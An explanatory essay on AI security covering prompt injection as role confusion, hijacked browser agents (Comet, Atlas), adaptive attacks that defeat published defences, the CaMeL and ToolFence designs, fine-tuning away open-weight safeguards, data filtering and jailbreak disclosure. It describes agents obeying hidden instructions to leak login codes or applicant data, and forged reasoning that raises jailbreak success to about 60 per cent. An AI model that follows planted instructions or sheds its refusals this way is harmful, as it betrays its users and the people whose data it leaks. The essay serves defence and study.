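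In the NCSC post, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The post describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary one, but David C thinks an LLM will stay confusable, so designers should assume that an attacker could get it to use any tool it has. Under one simple rule in the post, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant would therefore lose access to the user's files while it read a stranger's email. If the remaining risk is too high, David C writes, an LLM may be the wrong technology for the job.

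SQL injection did enormous damage even though a fix was available. Attackers have used it since the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites still lacked the fix. The NCSC expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add LLMs to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of roles. They took passages of ordinary web text, which belong to no role, and wrapped each passage in each of the five role tags in turn. They then trained a probe to predict which tag surrounded the text from the model's internal activity at each token. Since the passages were identical in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

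The researchers first used the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning, and the user's messages 3 per cent. The figure for the reasoning was still 83 per cent when the researchers removed every tag, and 85 per cent when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. So the style of the writing produced the same internal signal as the tag, and outweighed the tag when the two disagreed.

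In a typical injection, text that reads like a user's request arrives inside a web page. Ye and colleagues imitated this in tests of four models by putting user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. The probes still gave the messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text, and never more than a 20 per cent probability of being tool text.

The confusion also affected what models did. Models give great weight to their own reasoning, so the researchers added text imitating that reasoning to harmful requests. On a standard test, six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4 per cent of the requests, with or without ordinary jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, attacks succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not evaluating the arguments at all. When the researchers kept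 the arguments but changed the style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

For ordinary injections, the researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, varying only the text around the command. The success rate was 2 per cent among the attempts that the probe rated least like user text and 70 per cent among those it rated most like user text. This is a correlation, and some other feature of the wording could explain part of it. But the experiment with rewritten arguments changed the style directly, and its result also suggests that style has an effect.

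The researchers probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion weights, and larger models may keep roles apart better. In an online account of the work, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount any text that resembles their own reasoning, which would make genuine reasoning less useful too. Probes so far also detect injections only moderately well. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested an adapted version of the probes on two models and got scores from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

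The paper calls training against known attacks a "perpetual whack-a-mole problem", but leaves open whether a better design could separate the roles. Ye went further in July 2026, telling MIT Technology Review that there was "a real probability" of the problem being "fundamentally unsolvable". The magazine's article, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, opened with the stronger claim that full security is impossible. The experiments show that current training has failed to teach several existing models to rely on tags, but this does not establish that full security is impossible, because a future model could be different.

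### Fixes for one attack at a time

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can click and type for the user. In July 2025, two employees of Brave, a rival browser maker, found that a hidden comment on a web page could take control of the assistant when the user asked it to summarise the page. In their demonstration, the assistant gave the attacker the user's email address and a one-time login code, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

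According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, so Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. In October Brave got instructions into Comet by hiding them in a screenshot as text too faint for a person to notice. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), Chaikin and Sahib also described a flaw in the Fellou browser and concluded that injection was "a systemic challenge" for every AI browser.

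Brave was building a similar assistant, so it had a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged the first one. Both of Brave's attacks worked because Comet passed a page's content to the model without separating it from the user's request. As with Spectre's variants, blocking one attack didn't fix the underlying flaw, so another attack could use it.

OpenAI looks for new attacks on its browser agent, Atlas, before outsiders find them. It trained a language model to invent injections, try them on a simulated copy of the agent and learn from the results. In one successful attack, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but it came across the attacker's email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. Yet OpenAI's *Continuously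 hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks after the NCSC's post, says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to online scams. This admission is significant because OpenAI was promoting the product at the time.

Academic defences have done no better against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks.

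| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Adds wording to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | PIGuard | 71% |
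| Runs a hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
| Runs a hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Meta SecAlign had reported a rate of 2 per cent on the same set of tasks. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

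Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. A typical criminal would get worse results than those in the table, and the researchers note that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. But all 12 defences rely on a model to recognise hostile text or resist it. The study did not test CaMeL, a defence that does not rely on a model to do either, although five of the study's 14 authors had helped to design it.

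### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, a defence published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, assumes that a model may obey a hostile email it reads. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

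Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses this request to explain the system. The privileged model turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
bob = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
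send_email(to=bob, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

Now suppose the latest email comes from an attacker. It tells any assistant that reads it to forward the whole inbox, and it gives the attacker's address as Bob's.

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. It has not seen the email, so the email cannot add a step to the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the first line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
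3. The quarantined model reads the email and may try to do what it asks. But it has no tool for forwarding an inbox, and the interpreter accepts nothing from it except an email address. The most the attacker can achieve is a wrong address.
4. The interpreter labels this address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a rule that the assistant may write freely only to addresses the user trusts. The attacker's address isn't one of them, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

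Willison's original design lacked the last two steps, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. That would have done little harm, but if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a contract, the attacker would have received it. CaMeL labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and these labels follow the data through the program.

Google had used similar reasoning when it adopted site isolation in Chrome.

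CaMeL does not stop every attack. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the user may believe. If the plan calls for one action when an email mentions a refund and another when it doesn't, whoever writes the email can choose which action is taken. Somebody also has to write the rules about data and keep them up to date. The fifth step depends on the user reading the question. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users get tired of approving too many actions, and Willison fears that they will end up approving everything.

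The interpreter can also have faults. It runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of that language make it hard to guarantee where data can go. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. Other researchers found that the interpreter sometimes fails to label a value as untrusted when it depends only indirectly on untrusted data. But these are problems in ordinary code, which a programmer can find and correct.

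### What CaMeL costs

An assistant with CaMeL completes fewer tasks. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, measured this on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
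| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

The figures for completed tasks come from runs without any attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks carried out by a team of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival system, while one of Peters-Gill's co-authors had helped to design CaMeL. The two groups had opposite interests but found similar losses, so a drop of about 20 points is probably right for models below the top rank.

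CaMeL is also slow. In a sample of AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues found that it took almost 13 times as long as an undefended agent. The usual defences against Meltdown and Spectre slow computers down far less.

Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL plans before it reads. If the user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the privileged model can't know in advance which tools it will need. An ordinary agent can read the email and then add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL could follow only the paths included in its plan. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the agent that had asked for it continued without noticing. Better models seem to write plans that cover more possibilities, which would explain why the strongest ones lose less performance.

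Much of this loss is hard to avoid, because the restriction that stops an attacker from adding a step also blocks useful steps that nobody planned. Other secure designs make a similar trade. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities. The paper's designs all protect an agent by preventing it from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

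### Systems since CaMeL

Companies increasingly use teams of agents, and CaMeL can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send a summary of the applications to a coworker. The first agent fetched the data and the second had it summarised, and neither changed its plan. But the second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

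Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data to each other separately, much like the placeholders that prevent SQL injection. The team ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The stricter version reduced the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points.

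ToolFence replaces the fixed plan with a list of permissions. A language model draws up the list from the user's request, for example allowing one payment to the account named in a particular bill. A conventional program then checks every action against the list. If the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, a second model decides whether to add it. This model is not directly exposed to what the agent reads. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence completed 64.3 per cent of tasks, 2 percentage points fewer than with no defence, and no attack succeeded. It took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent.

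These figures are much better than CaMeL's, but ToolFence relies on a model to decide whether to grant each new permission, and its designers found that the model can be too permissive. On a harder test, in which attacks were spread over many steps, 29.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against ToolFence, 35.2 per cent against CaMeL and 76.3 per cent against an undefended agent.

CaMeL also let through 12.3 per cent of attacks that hid instructions in tool descriptions, probably because its privileged model reads those descriptions and treats them as trusted. CaMeL therefore protects only against instructions from sources that its designers thought to treat as untrusted.

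*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that run commands on a computer, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it. Only a model trained to resist injection did measurably better. The paper limits its finding about CaMeL to this adaptation, which kept CaMeL's rules about data but left out the two models and the interpreter. Still, the test shows that a company can't count on CaMeL's results if it copies only part of the design.

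### Better training and better architecture

Training has made the leading models much harder to fool. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of attacks worked on GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent on Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks and was not measurably more secure. Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's designers, told MIT Technology Review that the mix of training and monitoring now "works pretty well", though perhaps not for highly sensitive uses.

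But those attacks came from a fixed and well-known set, the kind of test that had made the 12 broken defences look strong. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not prove immunity, and cite a large public contest in which every leading model was vulnerable to some attacks. The online account by Ye and colleagues cites a study from May 2026 in which automated attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4. Skilled human attackers would probably succeed more often. Attacks can also fail because a model is not capable enough to do what the attackers want. That may be why only 2.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed only 27.8 per cent of its tasks when nobody was attacking it.

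Even 1.5 per cent is a lot when attacks are easy to repeat. An attacker who emailed 10,000 people whose assistants failed at that rate could expect about 150 successes. Willison calls even 99 per cent "a failing grade" for a security filter.

A different architecture might do more than further training. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and some researchers have tried to encode the token's role in those numbers, so that every word of a web page carries a mark of where it came from. An attacker who can only write text could not remove the mark. But attackers usually can't forge today's tags either, and models go by the style of the text anyway, so a stronger mark would help only if the model learned to rely on it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, expect that resistance will take "fundamental advances in AI science".

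Even an agent that could perfectly tell roles apart would face some hard cases, because users often want it to follow a stranger's instructions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a website emails the user a login code and says to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not log in. Whether the agent should obey depends on what the user asked for, so a label showing where the text came from is not enough to decide. An agent that can pay bills therefore needs a separate check on who gets the money, however well its developer has trained it.

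## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Users have good reason to leave CaMeL and ToolFence switched on, because these defenses protect them. Classifiers that block dangerous requests protect other people from the user, so they work only while someone other than the user controls them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and can no longer correct, monitor or withdraw the copies. A flaw in those weights is therefore the closest thing in AI to a flaw in boot ROM.

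In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could remove that model from the download sites, which would make it harder to find, but people could keep using and sharing their copies.

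### What the download leaves behind

A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out. The developer also cannot ban accounts or log conversations, because users need no account and run the model on computers the developer cannot see. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights.

Further training can remove a model's refusal training. Anyone with the weights can do this by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training with their own examples. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo the existing ones. This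 is probably because refusal training teaches a model when to withhold what it knows but doesn't remove the knowledge.

Some open-weight models will attempt harmful tasks even if no one has tampered with their safeguards. In July 2026, British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, days before its weights were due to be released. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network.

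### Looking for limits on exposure

Most owners of phones with the checkm8 flaw are safe because an attacker needs the phone itself, a separate processor protects the keys to its data, and the exploit doesn't survive a restart. Open-weight models lack these protections. An attacker can download a copy from anywhere, that copy contains everything the model learned, and any modifications remain after a restart.

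The hardware needed to run a large model somewhat limits who can use it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Renting those at $4 per chip per hour would cost $72 an hour, which is too much for many hobbyists but not for a criminal group. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, compressed the same way, would fit on one chip.

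Users can also pay a company to run an open model for them. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A hosting company can filter requests and ban customers as the original developer would, but a banned customer can try another host.

Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes skill, but only one person needs that skill. Once they publish the modified model, anyone can download it, much as police forces can buy checkm8 as a finished product.

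Missing knowledge is the last possible limit on misuse of an open-weight model. No prompt can extract a fact that isn't in the weights, so an attacker has to find the missing material and supply it to the model.

### Removing dangerous material before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and kept text about biological threats out of the training data for some of them. To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, they measured success with fairly harmless questions on related subjects, such as virology. Their filter had two stages:

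1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten, went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about biological threats.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they could not compare the answer choices side by side.

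The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the other methods.

Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of the tokens these models were trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier and expect the real one to be obtaining the text. The project that produced their biology documents and test questions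 had cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. On this view, filtering protects best when few people have the knowledge and poorly when an attacker can download it.

The protein study is an example of the second case. Its models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and the researchers left out viral ones. Anyone can get viral sequences from public databases, so an attacker pays only for computing.

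| Study | Size of model | What the researchers removed | Further training to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Text on biological threats | Up to 305 million tokens, or under $100 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion | Medical text | 0.1 million tokens |
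| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medical text | 2.09 million tokens |

The studies measured recovery in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last two rows come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Besides filtering, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 20 times as much text to restore the lost ability, but that was still only 2 million tokens, or about 15 novels.

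Filtering may work better on bigger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from documents and kept the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at medicine than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The gap grew with the size of the model, but Kimi K3 is more than 1,000 times larger than anything they tested.

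A second weakness of filtering is that a model can still use knowledge it reads in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. Other safeguards could prevent this, but none worked when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

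### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than virology knowledge because they overlap with ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to remove them from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

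It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
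| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The drop from 90.5 to 81 per cent compares two versions of the same model. The version that people can download is far better at hacking than K3. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the removal took away about a sixth of that gain.

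This only partly tested filtering. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering from the beginning might work better, but a model good enough at programming might still work out much of what was filtered out. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap, here between programming and hacking, as an open problem.

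Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the public can use those models only through classifiers, and their providers can switch them off. Neither restriction applies to K3.1 Pro, so it could give attackers something new even if it is weaker. Moonshot's better argument is that DeepSeek's model was also open and scored higher. Moonshot also says that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

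K3 could do harm even at 33 per cent. In government tests, it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

### How long a flawed model lasts

People use phones with a boot ROM flaw for eight years or more, but the phones eventually break or go unused. A file of weights doesn't wear out, and copying it is almost free. However, models go out of date much faster than phones.

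*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Several leading open models since 2024 were two to six months behind. The lag may be longer for hacking ability. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, shortly before K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

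An open model may be the best for only a few months, but it remains available long after that. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2.67 million public model collections in February on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models there between November 2023 and March 2026. These totals do not show how many people still run an old model, because automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and someone who keeps a copy never has to download it again.

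An attacker would normally choose the newest model, so an old one matters mainly when its successors are safer. If Moonshot's next model had no hacking ability, attackers could go back to K3.1 Pro. Better filtering can keep attackers from gaining new abilities, but it can't remove those that earlier open models already have.

Those abilities lose their value faster in some subjects than in others. Software developers fix known flaws, and defenders get better tools, so a model that finds serious flaws today may find few worth exploiting in five years. Knowledge about dangerous viruses would probably stay useful longer, because vaccines take much more time to develop and distribute than software updates.

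### The case for publishing weights

Nobody can recall an open model, so the people who depend on it can keep using it. A hospital that runs one on its own servers can't lose access to it in one evening, as Fable 5's users did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open software and chose its examples accordingly, but a hosted model could not work without a connection.

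Outsiders can also examine an open model in ways that a hosted one doesn't allow. Researchers needed access to the internal activity of OpenAI's open models to show that models confuse a user's words with text from a web page. However, Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data, so outsiders can test what such a model knows but can't check what its developer filtered out.

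Owners can also repair their copies of an open model, whereas iPhone owners can't repair a boot ROM. A company that finds a fault can fine-tune its own copy without waiting for the developer. But other copies keep the fault unless their owners install the repair, and people who want to keep the fault won't install it.

Any control over an open model's dangerous abilities therefore has to come before its release. The US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, while in October China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it before giving up control. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for 12 days before it published the weights. In that time, users can discover some jailbreaks, but users can't show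 how the model would behave after an attacker had fine-tuned it. The developer has to fine-tune the model and test it before publishing the weights.

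## Secrecy before disclosure, for chips and for models

People who find a flaw in a processor or a hosted model usually tell the maker before the public, so that the maker has time to prepare a defence. In the security field, the agreed period of silence is called an embargo. The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted seven months and ended early because outsiders worked out the secret. AI developers have no settled practice for disclosure. Some researchers with a serious jailbreak could find nobody to report it to, and others could report theirs only if they agreed to stay silent even after it was fixed.

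### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives manufacturers 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw. It reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The team says this report left out Meltdown because they had thought it unlikely that a program could read kernel memory directly. They later tried it, found that it worked, and reported Meltdown too.

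The 90 days would have ended on 30 August. AMD wrote in a letter to Congress that Google extended the deadline first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January.

Meanwhile other people were finding the same flaws. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh published an account of trying to read kernel memory through speculative execution. The attempt failed, but the idea was right. By the end of the year three teams had found Meltdown and two people had found Spectre, all independently. All of them reported the flaws to the chip makers and kept quiet in public.

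The patches gave the secret away. Linux developers work in public, so from October anyone could read the patches that became KPTI. The developers could innocently explain them as a way to hide the location of the kernel's data, which they also did. But the patches slowed computers down, and the developers were adding them unusually fast. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked them not to enable the change on AMD chips, explaining that those chips do not let a program read privileged data, even speculatively. Careful readers could infer that Intel's chips did.

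The Register reported a serious Intel flaw on 2 January. The next day a researcher in Amsterdam announced a working attack, and Google and the chip makers published that afternoon, six days earlier than planned.

### Who knew and who did not

| Group | When they learned |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 2017 |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the largest Linux companies | During the embargo |
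| Some antivirus companies | Several weeks before disclosure, from Microsoft |
| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December |
| OpenBSD, a similar system, and many small cloud companies | At disclosure |
| US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team | 3 January, after the press reports |

Members of the House of Representatives wrote to seven companies that January to ask about the secrecy. Intel replied that it had not told the government about the flaws because it had no sign that anyone had exploited them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had let the chip makers decide whether to tell the government.

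At a Senate hearing in July 2018, senators were most troubled by reports that Intel had told Chinese companies about the flaws before it told the US government. Senator Bill Nelson thought it highly likely that the Chinese government had known too. Arm's witness confirmed that Arm had warned its customers in China because they, like its other customers, had to prepare defences. Nobody showed that China had used the flaws, but the companies had in effect decided which governments might hear of them first.

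Another witness was Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the disclosure of security flaws since 1988. The companies had not told CERT/CC in advance either. On 3 January the center first advised the public to replace the processor, which hardly anyone could do, but it soon recommended installing updates instead.

### Why hardware embargoes run long

A website's owner can fix an SQL injection flaw alone in an afternoon, but defending against Spectre's second variant required work from many companies. Intel had to write new microcode, and operating-system developers had to write code that used it. Computer makers then had to put the microcode into BIOS updates, and cloud companies had to restart huge numbers of servers. Most of these steps depended on an earlier one. Rival companies also have to release patches at the same time, because one company's patch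 can reveal another's flaw, as the patches for Linux did.

The secrecy made it harder to prepare fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, complained in 2018 that Intel had not allowed the Linux companies to talk to each other, so each prepared its own fix.

For an ordinary bug, the kernel's developers will hold back a finished fix for 7 days at most, or 14 in exceptional cases. In 2019 they adopted a separate process for hardware:

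1. The chip maker sends an encrypted report to a small hardware security team, which is separate from the team for ordinary bugs.
2. The team chooses developers who know the affected code and tells the maker who they are.
3. Those developers agree to a memorandum of understanding. They do not sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that a company could enforce in court.
4. They work on a private mailing list. The maker tells them which other companies know, so that they can coordinate.
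5. Everyone involved agrees on a date and publishes together.

Under the rules, an embargo should last only as long as everyone needs to write and test their defences, and should not be extended for reasons such as the date of a conference talk. These rules would have prevented the duplicated work of 2017. They don't help a small cloud company or a rival operating system unless the chip maker chooses to include it in the embargo.

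### Was the secrecy worth it?

The embargo did give vendors useful time. When the news broke, Apple had already shipped defences against Meltdown and Linux had KPTI. Microsoft released a Windows update the same day. If Project Zero had published in August, attackers would have had a quick way to copy passwords from most Intel computers before a patch was finished. As far as anyone knows, no criminal used the flaws during the seven-month embargo.

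But while the flaws were secret, customers could not protect themselves or consider the flaws when buying a computer. In October 2017, four months after learning of Spectre, Intel launched a new generation of desktop processors that had both flaws. Intel had seven months to prepare repairs but still had to withdraw its first microcode updates in January.

The delay before disclosure seems justified, but the choice of whom to tell during it does not. The companies presumably told few people to prevent leaks, yet the decisive clues came from the public work of people who had been told. Telling CERT/CC and a few more operating-system developers would have added some risk of an earlier leak but spared many people a week of confusion.

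### An early embargo on a model

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others tried the same approach on ChatGPT. They found that if they asked it to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped repeating it and began to print text it had memorised in training, including personal details such as real people's email addresses and phone numbers. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages.

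The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. They distinguished the exploit from the vulnerability. The exploit was asking the model to repeat a word, which OpenAI could block with a filter or by training the model to refuse. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised so much text, all of which stayed in the weights even if the request was blocked.

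Once the ChatGPT embargo ended, anyone could start looking for another request with the same effect as the blocked one. Defences against single Spectre attacks also leave other attacks possible. But when a hardware embargo ends, customers generally get an update that they can install and test, while ChatGPT's users had to trust that the provider had blocked the request.

### Where to report a jailbreak

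The 2023 researchers included employees of Google and knew whom to contact. Most people who find a jailbreak have a harder time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They found these routes in August 2026:

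| Developer | Way to report a jailbreak | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | Yes, once they have agreed the timing |
| OpenAI, for the same kinds of weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | The NDA covers all findings |
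| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No stated terms |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No stated terms |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | No stated terms |

The Fable 5 programme is the closest to a normal software embargo, and Anthropic set it up after the government had forced the model offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the programme's openness is due more to outside pressure than to the seriousness of the risk, because a jailbreak that helps someone build a chemical weapon poses at least as serious a risk.

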